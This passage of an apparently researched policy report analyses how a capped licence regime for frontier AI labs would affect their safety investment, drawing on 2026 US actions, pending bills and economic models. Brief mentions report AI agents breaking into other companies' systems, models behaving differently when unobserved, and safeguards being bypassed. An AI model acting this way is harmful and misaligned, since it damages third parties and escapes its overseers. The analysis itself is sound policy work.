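# How a licensed oligopoly in frontier AI would change labs' incentives to invest in safety

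## What a licensed oligopoly in frontier AI would be

A licensed oligopoly is a market in which the state licenses a few firms and keeps others out. Mobile phone networks work this way in most countries because radio spectrum is scarce. No country is known to limit the number of companies that may train frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. But politicians and AI companies have discussed licences for frontier models since 2023, and in 2026 the US government began to influence when particular models could go on sale. If a government went further and licensed only a few labs, those labs would earn profits that newcomers could not compete away. It is not obvious whether they would then invest more or less in safety.

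Suppose a government licenses three labs to train models above some level of capability. A fourth company has the chips, staff and investors to do the same, but the regulator rejects its application because the law allows only three licences. Customers who would have gone to the fourth company now buy from the other three, probably at higher prices. The three licensed labs have more money, more to lose if the regulator revokes their licences, and one fewer rival. Each of those changes could affect how carefully they work.

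A licence is state permission that a company must have to carry out an activity. An entry barrier is anything that makes it harder for a new firm to start competing than for an existing firm to continue; a licence can be one, and so can the price of a training run. An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each must take account of what the others do. Licence rent is the profit a firm earns above a normal return because entry is restricted. Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power a lab uses to lower the chance or size of harm from its models. It also includes delay, because holding back a finished model for another month of testing can cost a lab more than the testers' salaries.

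### Four arrangements called licensing

People use the word "licensing" for at least four different things.

1. Registration. A lab must tell the state that it exists and file information about its models. The state cannot refuse.
2. Approval of each model. Any company may build a model, but the state can stop that model's release.
3. An open licence. The state judges the company, not just the product, and every company that meets the conditions gets a licence, as every competent driver gets a driving licence.
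4. A capped licence. The state fixes the number of licences, and a company that meets every condition can still go without.

Only a cap on the number of labs guarantees protected rents, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each lab earns $12 billion a year before fixed costs if there are three labs, $8 billion if there are four, $5.5 billion if there are five and $4 billion if there are six. Suppose also that each lab's fixed costs are $5 billion a year, including a normal return for investors. Under registration or an open licence, companies enter as long as they can cover those costs. Five labs enter, each making $0.5 billion a year in excess profit, and a sixth stays out because it would lose money. Under a cap of three, each lab makes $7 billion a year in excess profit.

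High compliance costs can also limit the number of labs, even without a legal cap. If licence conditions add $4 billion a year to every lab's costs, a fourth lab would earn $8 billion in revenue against total costs of $9 billion, so only three would remain. Each of the three would make a profit of $3 billion instead of $7 billion, because they pay the compliance costs too. But if the new costs fall only on newcomers, say because the regulator based its conditions on procedures the incumbents already follow, the three established labs each keep the full $7 billion, as they would under a legal cap. A licensing system that is open on paper can therefore be capped in practice, depending on who bears the compliance costs.

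A cap on licences protects the holders' rents only from competitors that need a licence. New York City limited the number of its taxi medallions for decades, and by 2014 a medallion sold for around $1 million, nearly all of which was licence rent. Then Uber and Lyft brought in cars that the medallion system did not cover, and the price collapsed. In frontier AI, the equivalent would be a developer beyond the licence's reach, such as a foreign lab or a publisher of downloadable models.

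### The proposals of 2023

Licensing entered American AI politics on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and could revoke those licences. The company itself openly advocated licensing for powerful models that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Critics suspected a market leader of asking the state to keep its competitors out. Altman had not proposed a limit on the number of licences, though, so whether licensing would have kept competitors out depends on how costly the conditions would have been to meet.

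In the July 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed safety standards for frontier models, a duty on developers to register and report, and ways to enforce both, possibly including licences. Their proposal treats licensing as a stricter step beyond registration.

That September, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who led the subcommittee where Altman had testified, released a framework for legislation. The text from Blumenthal's office treats registration and licensing as one requirement. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" would have to register with an independent oversight body, and their licences would depend on programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants. Its staff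 would face strict conflict-of-interest rules, because the senators worried that the industry would capture its regulator. The senators didn't limit the number of licences, so this was an open licence, and they left the oversight body to decide how expensive the conditions would be.

Congress did not enact it. According to CSIS, the federal government then became worried about overregulation and came to oppose even the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

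### What the US government did in 2026

The change back began in April 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Some administration officials then talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

The order that President Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was much milder. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide whether a model's cyber abilities are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model". Agencies were to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release to other "trusted partners", whom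 the developer and the government would choose together. Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, this is a review of each model with no power to refuse release, and it is weaker than compulsory registration.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to the company's Mythos and Fable models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the episode in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter came after a US company, which the firm does not name,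 warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Mayer Brown called the action unprecedented because the department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled export and had previously advised that remote access to software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the department had acted without an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) described the action as a licence requirement on "the public distribution" of a model, which is a fair description of its effect, whatever its legal form. Of the four arrangements, this was approval of a model, imposed on one company after release.

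The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26, in a second letter, it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. Everyone else still had no access under what Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called an "ad hoc regulatory regime". On June 30 the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

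OpenAI, meanwhile, released its new model, GPT-5.6, on June 26 to only a small group of trusted partners, explaining that the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8. The Center for American Progress, which assembled this chronology, concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government is in effect licensing models. It argues that OpenAI had just watched what happened to Anthropic, so it was not really free to refuse a request from the same government. It adds that an administration free to decide in secret could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's.

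The first part of that argument is persuasive. The second is a warning about what could happen, and the record so far does not support it. Anthropic's models were back on general terms after 18 days and GPT-5.6 after 12. A lab can lose sales during delays that long, and for part of June Anthropic's rivals could sell their best models while Anthropic could not. But nobody kept a lab out of the market, and licence rent lasts only if competitors are excluded.

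In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it. The threshold at which a model falls under the order is classified, and the government shares it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting on the framework had agreed to the arrangement, while smaller labs were unhappy. They had some reason to be, because a newcomer without that information has to guess at a threshold that informed labs can plan their next models around. This is still approval of each model and not a licence for a company, but the secrecy also makes it a modest barrier to entry.

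On September 29 Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the leaders of six firms: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They also promised to work on keeping their systems from hacking into others "in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), because OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

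On December 3 the six labs agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. They are to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

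The Accord is none of the four arrangements. Signing it gives a company no right that others lack, and Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, has not signed. Unlike the earlier measures, it has a short list of named incumbents who settle their obligations directly with the government. The text allows for putting the steps into law "over time". The Accord doesn't commit anyone to creating a licensed oligopoly, but one would result if a future law gave the signatories rights as well as duties and closed the list.

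### The bills before Congress

As far as their texts and published descriptions show, none of the bills under consideration in early December 2026 would cap the number of labs, though some come much closer to doing so than others.

The mildest proposals impose duties on developers without requiring them to hold a licence. A bipartisan discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, with liability of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft contains no licence, and its revenue threshold favours entrants, since small newcomers would be exempt from duties that established rivals must meet. In July Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the draft's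 sponsors, introduced a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act*. It would require developers to register with a new official in the Commerce Department. The bill's licences would go to the outside organisations that check the developers' work, according to Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026).

Several newer proposals would let the government block models. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block models it judges unsafe, subject to appeal in the federal courts. Reuters reported the terms in September, and Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that no text had appeared. A revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would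 also let the government block models, but it includes no binding federal safety standards.

The revised bill is the least prescriptive of three that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3 (Targeted News Service), would require approval before each release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this "a full-on licensing regime", but in this report's terms it is compulsory approval of each model. The distinction matters for rents because a newcomer with a safe model would have as good a claim to approval as OpenAI. The cost of obtaining approval could still favor large labs, which can spread it over far more revenue than small ones.

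Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. This discussion draft, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the labs to test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow. Because such a limit would bind every lab at once, it could slow a race among labs without reducing their number. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

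The Ban Superintelligence Act, backed by Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, comes closest to licensing companies themselves. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits to labs that want to work on "advanced" AI. Its secretary would define "advanced", move the threshold as the technology advances, and have complete access to the labs' data centres and software. Prison terms would run up to 20 years. The sponsors want to restrain the industry, apparently not to enrich a few companies in it, but a permit system with that much discretion could end up with three permit holders as easily as thirty. The companies best placed to get permits would be those already able to satisfy an inspector.

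American policy has thus moved toward approving models. Licensing companies is a marginal proposal, and a cap on their number is not part of the debate. If a licensed oligopoly did emerge, it would more likely result from expensive conditions and official discretion than from a law limiting the number of companies.

### Three channels from rents to safety

The first way licence rents could raise safety investment is by paying for it. In the invented example above, each of the three labs has about $7 billion a year more than it would have had under open entry, and some of that could go to safety researchers and longer testing. But a lab that cares only about profit will pay for any safety work that earns back its cost, borrowing if it must, and will skip the rest however rich it is. Extra money changes a lab's behaviour only if it could not raise the funds before, or if the people in charge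 value safety for its own sake and now have the money to act on that.

Rents also give a lab a reason to protect its licence. Economists call the present value of the future profits that come with a licence its charter value. At a discount rate of 10%, a rent of $7 billion a year is worth about $70 billion, so a lab would gain roughly $700 million a year by cutting its yearly chance of losing the licence by one percentage point. If five labs competed under an open licence and each earned half a billion dollars of rent a year, the same reduction in risk would be worth only $50 million a year to each. Banking has the longest record of this mechanism. The incentive works only if the regulator is actually willing to revoke a licence, and for unsafe conduct rather than political offence. With three labs in the market, that threat may be hard to believe, since carrying it out would remove a third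 of the suppliers.

Of the three, relief from rivalry is the hardest to classify as helping or hurting safety. A lab that expects a competitor to release first has a reason to cut its testing short, and having fewer competitors might reduce that pressure. But customers who dislike a careless lab would also have fewer alternatives, so the lab would have less reason to fear losing them. The three licence holders would still be racing one another, perhaps for a larger prize than before. And an American licence would do nothing to slow DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers that the Center for American Progress counts among those building frontier models.

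## Safety that customers pay for, with and without rivals

Some safety work pays for itself. If a lab trains its model to stop inventing court cases, law firms buy more of it. If the model stops encouraging distressed users to harm themselves, the lab faces fewer lawsuits. These benefits are private because they go to the lab that paid for the work. Other benefits are shared with rivals and the public. When a lab publishes a better method for detecting deception in models, every competitor can use it without paying for the research. When a lab makes a catastrophe less likely, most of the people it protects are not its customers.

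Plenty of safety work also makes products more appealing to customers. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to guide a model's training, largely as alignment research, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough for companies to sell.

The case for fewer labs is clearest when safety work benefits the whole industry. Suppose a new safety method costs $250 million to develop and would save the industry $1 billion in accidents, spread evenly over the labs. One of five equal labs would get back $200 million, so it would not fund the work. One of three would get back $333 million, so it would profit even if the other two contributed nothing. It might still wait, hoping another lab would pay first, but three labs can agree to split the cost more easily than five can. If the method would also spare the public $20 billion of harm,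 a profit-seeking lab would leave that benefit out of its calculation whether it had four rivals, two or none.

Half a century of economic research on product quality does not clearly support the usual worry about private benefits, which is that customers with nowhere else to go will put up with a worse product.

### The marginal buyer and the average buyer

Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traced the problem to what a seller cannot learn from prices. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price has to set it low enough for its least eager customer, whom economists call the marginal buyer. If it improves the product and wants to keep the same number of customers, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to that buyer. Other customers might have paid much more, but the monopolist cannot see this in its sales figures. The improvement's value to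 society depends on what it is worth to the average buyer.

Ellison (2022), in *Monopoly*, a set of MIT lecture slides, writes out the conditions for both. Let s be the level of quality, here safety, and c(s) the cost per customer of providing it. Buyers have types θ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and v(s, θ) is the most that a buyer of type θ would pay. Higher types will pay more. A lab that sells to a fraction q of these buyers serves the types from 1 − q up to 1, so it charges v(s, 1 − q) and earns q[v(s, 1 − q) − c(s)]. It chooses s so that

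∂v/∂s (s, 1 − q) = c′(s).

The left side is what a little more safety is worth to the marginal buyer, and the right side is what it adds to the cost per customer. A planner who wanted the greatest total benefit would put an average over all the lab's customers on the left:

(1/q) ∫ ∂v/∂s (s, θ) dθ = c′(s), with the integral running from θ = 1 − q to θ = 1.

Suppose extra testing costs $5 per customer and is worth $3 to the marginal buyer and $8 to the average one. The lab could raise its price by only $3, so it would lose $2 per customer and skips the testing. With a million customers, the testing would reduce the lab's profit by $2 million but leave customers $5 million better off, because they would pay $3 more for something worth $8 to them on average. Skipping it therefore costs society a net $3 million.

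A monopolist can also invest too much in safety. If testing is worth $8 to the marginal buyer but only $3 to the average buyer, the monopolist does it even though it costs more than it is worth to buyers overall. This is plausible in AI because the enthusiasts who already subscribe may care little about safety, while a hospital may be holding out because it cares a great deal.

*Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing* (Amir, Gama and Maret, 2019) restates Spence's result that a monopolist may supply too much or too little quality if output is fixed, but always supplies too little if the price is fixed. At a fixed price, it gains only from the new customers that better quality attracts, because it cannot charge existing customers more for the improvement. A government that capped the labs' prices as well as their number would therefore weaken their reason to pay for safety, unless it also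 set safety standards. Low prices would not show that a protected lab was serving its customers well, either. In one of the paper's examples, the monopolist picks a quality of 1 and charges 2, while a planner would pick a quality of 3 and charge 9.

But Ellison points out that a monopolist usually sells to fewer people than a planner would, and that those who still buy at the higher price tend to value quality most. The product can then be fairly good even though the monopolist gives too much weight to the marginal buyer. If all buyers are alike, the marginal buyer is also the average one, so the monopolist chooses the right quality.

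This analysis compares a monopolist with an ideal planner, but a government considering a cap is choosing between, say, five labs and three. When labs have close rivals, many of their marginal buyers are deciding which lab to use. With fewer rivals, more of those buyers are deciding whether to use AI at all. A cap would make labs more careful if people who hesitate to use AI care more about safety than people who switch between labs, and less careful if the reverse is true. Spence's theory cannot establish which group cares more.

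The incentive to invest in safety also depends on whether its cost rises with the number of customers. It does in Ellison's analysis, but much of what labs do for safety costs about the same however many people use the model. Suppose a testing programme costs each lab $400 million a year and lets it charge each customer $3 more, and that the industry has 500 million customers. If five labs share the market equally, each has 100 million customers, so the programme would bring in $300 million and no lab would run it. If a cap reduced the number of labs to three, each would have about 167 million customers and the programme would bring in $500 million, so all three would run it. Higher prices under the cap would drive some customers away, but the labs could lose up to a fifth of them and the programme would still cover its cost.

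Labs also sell several versions of their models, from free chatbots to expensive business contracts. *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988) examines a monopolist that offers different qualities to different buyers. The monopolist distorts the range of qualities it offers. A minimum quality standard raises the quality offered to the customers least willing to pay for it, without changing what the most willing customers get. If safety follows the same pattern, a standard in the licence would mostly help people on the cheap versions.

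### A lab and its competing clients

Many of a lab's customers are competing companies that build its model into their own products. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks how much safety these customers would pay for. The paper's example is travel agencies that use the same lab's model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the paper's basic economic model, the lab bears none of that damage.

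The companies act in this order:

1. The lab decides how much safety training data to add to its model.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the lab over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and demand sets their prices.

At each step the companies choose what is most profitable, knowing how the later steps will go. An agency's cost per sale is

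c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the amount of safety data from the lab and k is the amount from the agency. The number a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the accident costs that training can remove, and β measures how quickly more data remove them. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1. It shrinks the lab's contribution, because general data suit an agency's business less well than its own records do. The lab's data help every agency, while an agency's data help only itself.

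Each agency has a target level of safety and adds whatever data is needed, beyond what the lab has supplied, to reach it. If the lab supplies more, the agencies add less, but the total never falls.

Competition raises that target above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it sell more, partly by taking bookings from other agencies. The agency gains from those bookings, but the industry does not. In a rough calculation using Tsoy's formulas, with five agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), an agency values a cut in its own costs at about 2.3 times what the cut is worth to the industry. If β is 1, its target is about 50% above the level the agencies would choose as a cartel.

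Adding agencies can reduce safety, because each new agency takes some sales from the others, and an agency with fewer sales gains less from making each sale safer. On the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's target by about 17%. Safety rises with the number of agencies only when there are enough of them that the lab finds it worthwhile to do all the training itself.

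The lab has a different problem because it pays for its safety data before the bargaining starts and then has to share the benefit. Suppose the lab could spend $10 million on data that would save the agencies a total of $15 million. If the bargaining splits that gain equally, the lab's fees rise by only $7.5 million, so it doesn't buy the data. The agencies would be better off jointly paying the lab to buy it, but they negotiate one at a time, so they don't. Tsoy finds that the provider may underinvest for this reason. A subsidy to the lab, funded by a tax on the companies that benefit, could correct this.

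Tsoy's main model has only one lab, but an appendix sketches what happens with several. A second lab gives each agency an alternative, so the agency can insist on a lower fee. But the value of that alternative does not depend on how safe the first lab's model is. An extra dollar of safety work therefore raises the first lab's fees by as much as it would without a rival, and the lab does the same amount of it. In this model, restricting the market to a few licensed labs would therefore raise fees, but the labs would not spend the extra income on safety.

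The sketch only works if switching labs is costly for agencies. Otherwise, labs would undercut one another until none earned anything from its clients, and Tsoy expects such a market to end up with a single lab. The sketch also seems to assume that each lab serves as many agencies as it did before the cap. In the main model, a lab invests more when it has more clients, because the same data help all of them. If a cap gave each remaining lab more clients, those labs would have more reason to invest, as in the example of the $400 million testing programme.

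The appendix also covers downloadable models. An agency that could use one for free would pay the lab a lower fee. An agency that switched would generally end up with a less safe chatbot, because nobody would be adding safety data for all the agencies. A licence that raised labs' fees would push some clients toward downloadable models.

Tsoy also considers making the lab liable for accidents. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the lab changes only the fees, because the lab charges the agencies for the risk it has taken on. New liability increases safety investment when training can prevent most of the accidents it covers. When training cannot, new liability mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and investment can fall.

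The model excludes catastrophic risk and covers smaller errors that become predictably rarer as a lab adds training data. Its main measures of profit and welfare leave out harm to consumers that the companies do not pay for, so it is a model of safety's private benefits. Its most useful lesson about those benefits may be that capping the number of labs would not reduce competition among the travel agencies. They would still want a safer chatbot, and the lab could still charge them for part of the improvement.

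### Reputation as discipline

Advocates of an open market often argue that competition makes labs more careful, because a careless lab gets a bad reputation and loses customers to its rivals. This works only if customers notice the carelessness and have a better lab to switch to, and if the lab earns enough from them to care about losing them. Open entry gives customers more alternatives, but it also lowers what the lab earns from each customer.

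The invented figures from the previous section show how these effects can offset each other. A lab earned $5.5 billion a year before fixed costs when open entry led to five labs, and $12 billion when licensing limited the market to three. Suppose a scandal would drive away 30% of a lab's customers in the five-lab market, costing it about $1.65 billion a year. Customers in the three-lab market have fewer alternatives, so perhaps only 15% would leave, but the lab would lose $1.8 billion. The licensed lab therefore has slightly more reason to avoid the scandal, even though it would lose half the share of its customers. Open entry gives the stronger incentive only if fewer than about 14% would leave the licensed lab.

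A bad reputation also hurts a lab less when its competitors are no better. When OpenAI and Anthropic both reported break-ins by their AI agents, a customer alarmed by one company's report had little reason to move to the other. But an industry-wide failure can make the public trust AI less. Every lab then loses some business, and a lab with a third of the market loses more than a lab with a fifth. Having fewer labs therefore gives each one more reason to prevent failures of this kind.

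All of this applies only to failures that customers can see. A law firm will probably discover an invented court case within days. But it cannot tell whether the lab has protected its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft by a foreign government, whether the model behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved, or what the lab's staff let the model do before release. A lab could save money on all three and keep an excellent reputation until something went badly wrong. Rivalry might make this worse, because if customers compare labs on price, speed and visible mistakes, a lab under pressure has a reason to move money from hidden safety to the kind that customers notice.

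Amir and colleagues assume that buyers judge quality correctly, and cite organic food labels as one way this can happen. An independent inspector could help buyers judge AI in the same way. Six companies promised to hire auditors under September's voluntary accord, but those auditors will report to committees of the companies' own boards, so customers will learn little from them unless the companies publish the results.

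Information would solve only half of the problem, because customers may not pay for benefits that go mostly to other people. Organic food, for example, offers a private benefit to people who believe it is healthier and a shared one in cleaner soil and water. Amir and colleagues cite survey evidence that concern for health often raises what people will pay for it more than concern for the environment does. They also cite a 2002 OECD study that counted 27% of consumers in member countries as green consumers, but note that survey respondents tend to overstate what they would pay. So some customers would probably pay extra for a lab that reduced the risk of a catastrophe. But one customer's choice of lab barely changes that risk, and it would be surprising if many paid close to what the reduction is worth to the world.

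### What a regulator learns from several labs

If customers cannot judge hidden safety, a regulator has to, and it has its own reasons to want several labs. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, addresses the problem that a monopolist under ordinary regulation has little incentive to cut its costs. He proposes making the price each firm receives depend on the costs of similar firms. A firm then keeps what it saves by cutting its own costs and cannot get a higher price by reporting higher ones. In equilibrium, every firm puts the efficient amount of effort into cutting costs. Shleifer's example was Medicare, the US health programme for older people, which had begun paying hospitals a set amount for each type of case.

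His theory is about costs, but the same logic applies to safety. Suppose a lab tells its regulator that testing a model for help with biological weapons takes six months and would ruin its release schedule. If it is the only lab, the regulator has little basis for disputing this. If another lab does an equally thorough test in six weeks, the regulator can ask the first lab to do the same.

But a regulator that compares labs on the wrong measure could do harm. *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002) describes the fear that hospitals would cut corners once Medicare rewarded them only for saving money. Between 1980 and 1985 the average hospital stay of Medicare patients fell by a quarter. A 1991 survey of the research found little direct evidence that care had got worse. That is mildly reassuring, though quality of care is hard to measure and researchers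 can easily miss a decline.

Tangerås then works out how a regulator should compare two firms when it cares about quality as well as cost. Conditions in the industry may be good or bad, and only the firms know which. A single firm can claim that conditions are bad and ask for more money. With two firms, the regulator can offer a bonus to one that clearly outperforms the other. Neither wants to fall behind, so in good times both perform well and the regulator doesn't have to pay the bonus. Because it no longer overpays them, it can demand more quality, and expected quality rises. The scheme requires some signal of quality, such as patients' assessments or outside reviews, and such signals are still poor for hidden safety in AI models.

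Two firms are therefore enough in theory, but in practice regulators want many more. England and Wales have 16 water companies, each with a local monopoly, and their regulator, Ofwat, compares them to set prices and service targets. In January 2024 one of them, Pennon, bought a smaller one, SES, which supplies about 750,000 people. The CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024) found a realistic prospect that losing SES would harm Ofwat's ability to make comparisons. Ofwat's cost estimates would become less precise, and it could find it harder to set targets for things like leaks and supply interruptions. If losing one of 16 companies can weaken a regulator's comparisons, going from five AI labs to three looks serious.

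But the comparison with water probably overstates the loss. Ofwat needs many companies mainly because it estimates costs statistically. Mondaq's *The special merger regime for energy networks*, a trade commentary, points out that when there are few firms, regulators can compare their results more reliably than their costs. An AI regulator would mostly compare results, such as how often each lab's model gives dangerous help in the same test. With three labs, it could tell if one was doing much worse than the others, but not if all three were doing badly.

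A small group of labs might also find it easier to withhold information from the regulator. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, study two firms that face this kind of comparison year after year and can collude to defeat it. They find that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth. Labs might withhold information even without an agreement. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* describes the "ratchet effect", in which a firm that reveals low costs gets stricter terms the next time. If a lab shows it can finish a test in two weeks, the regulator may then require two weeks of testing for every release. The same paper notes that competitors often know things about each other that the regulator does not. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 followed a warning from another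 US company, which shows how useful such tips can be and why a regulator should ask who benefits from them.

A regulator can also rely less on comparing firms and more on inspecting each one. In a January 2026 white paper, Slaughter and May report, the British government concluded that water regulation relied too heavily on benchmarking, which can miss a particular company's risks, and proposed a supervisory team for each company. That is a better model for hidden safety in AI, because a shared test will not reveal how well a lab guards its weights, and it would be cheaper with three labs than with ten. It requires a regulator with enough skilled staff and the power to demand access. Armstrong and Sappington conclude in a survey of regulation and competition that competition tends to bring the greatest gains where regulators have limited information, resources and powers. Most governments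 are in that position on frontier AI today, so a government that capped the number of labs before it had inspectors inside them would give up one of its few ways to check what a lab tells it.

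## How the number of labs changes the choice between speed and safety

A lab chooses how fast to develop its models as well as how carefully, and both choices draw on the same chips, staff and months. The main argument for having fewer labs is that rivalry pushes labs toward speed. It has three premises:

1. Leading carries a prize. A lab that reaches a new level of capability first earns more than one that gets there a few months later.
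2. Speed takes resources from safety. A chip that is training the next model can't be testing the current one.
3. Each lab bears only part of the risk it creates. If one lab's haste caused a catastrophe, its rivals and the public would suffer too, and a profit-seeking lab leaves their losses out of its calculation. The part it leaves out is the hazard externality.

If all three are true, adding another lab makes the race more dangerous, because each existing lab has one more rival that could win it.

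There is reasonable support for the idea of a prize. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why an early lead might last. Users' questions and corrections help a lab improve its model, a lab with better internal models can use them to build the next ones faster, and customers who have built their work around one product are slow to leave it. The paper also cites research suggesting that the advantage from user data can be weak when learning levels off quickly. People also seem to respond to being behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants competed in a simplified AI race while the researchers varied the private cost of taking risks, and falling behind led participants to develop unsafely. Companies with boards and lawyers may behave differently from participants in a game,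 but the finding suggests that a cap on licences may not remove this pressure, since one of three licensed labs will still be in last place.

The claim that speed takes resources from safety is less certain, because some safety work also improves the product, as training on human feedback did for chatbots. The claim is most convincing when safety work delays a release, because a lab that holds a model back for a month of testing loses that month however useful the testing is.

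### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument into a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

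A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad for it as a disaster. In commercial terms, e is how much more a lab gains if it builds the safe AI than if a rival does.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e if the AI is safe, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

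s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five.

In this formula, the number of labs affects safety only through the product en. Going from five labs to three therefore leaves safety unchanged if e rises by two thirds, say from 0.5 to 0.83. A cap on licences could cause such a rise if it left more profit for the leading lab.

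The case for fewer teams also depends on what the teams know. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams skimp on safety and strong teams take precautions, because a strong team expects to win without cutting corners. Adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With e at 0.5 and µ at 1, the paper's formula gives a 56% probability of disaster for two teams and 72% for five. With µ at 5, so that capability matters far more than cutting corners, the probability falls from 3.0% for two teams to 1.3% for five.

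If the teams know everything about one another, adding teams always increases the danger. The strongest team bases its level of safety on its lead over the runner-up, and that lead tends to be smaller when there are more teams. Frontier labs are probably closer to this case than to the others, since they can test each other's released models within hours, although they know less about what their rivals have not yet released.

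In the model, each team makes one decision, one team wins the only prize, and only that team can cause a disaster. The teams have no budgets, so the model can't show whether richer labs would be safer.

### When extra money makes a race safer

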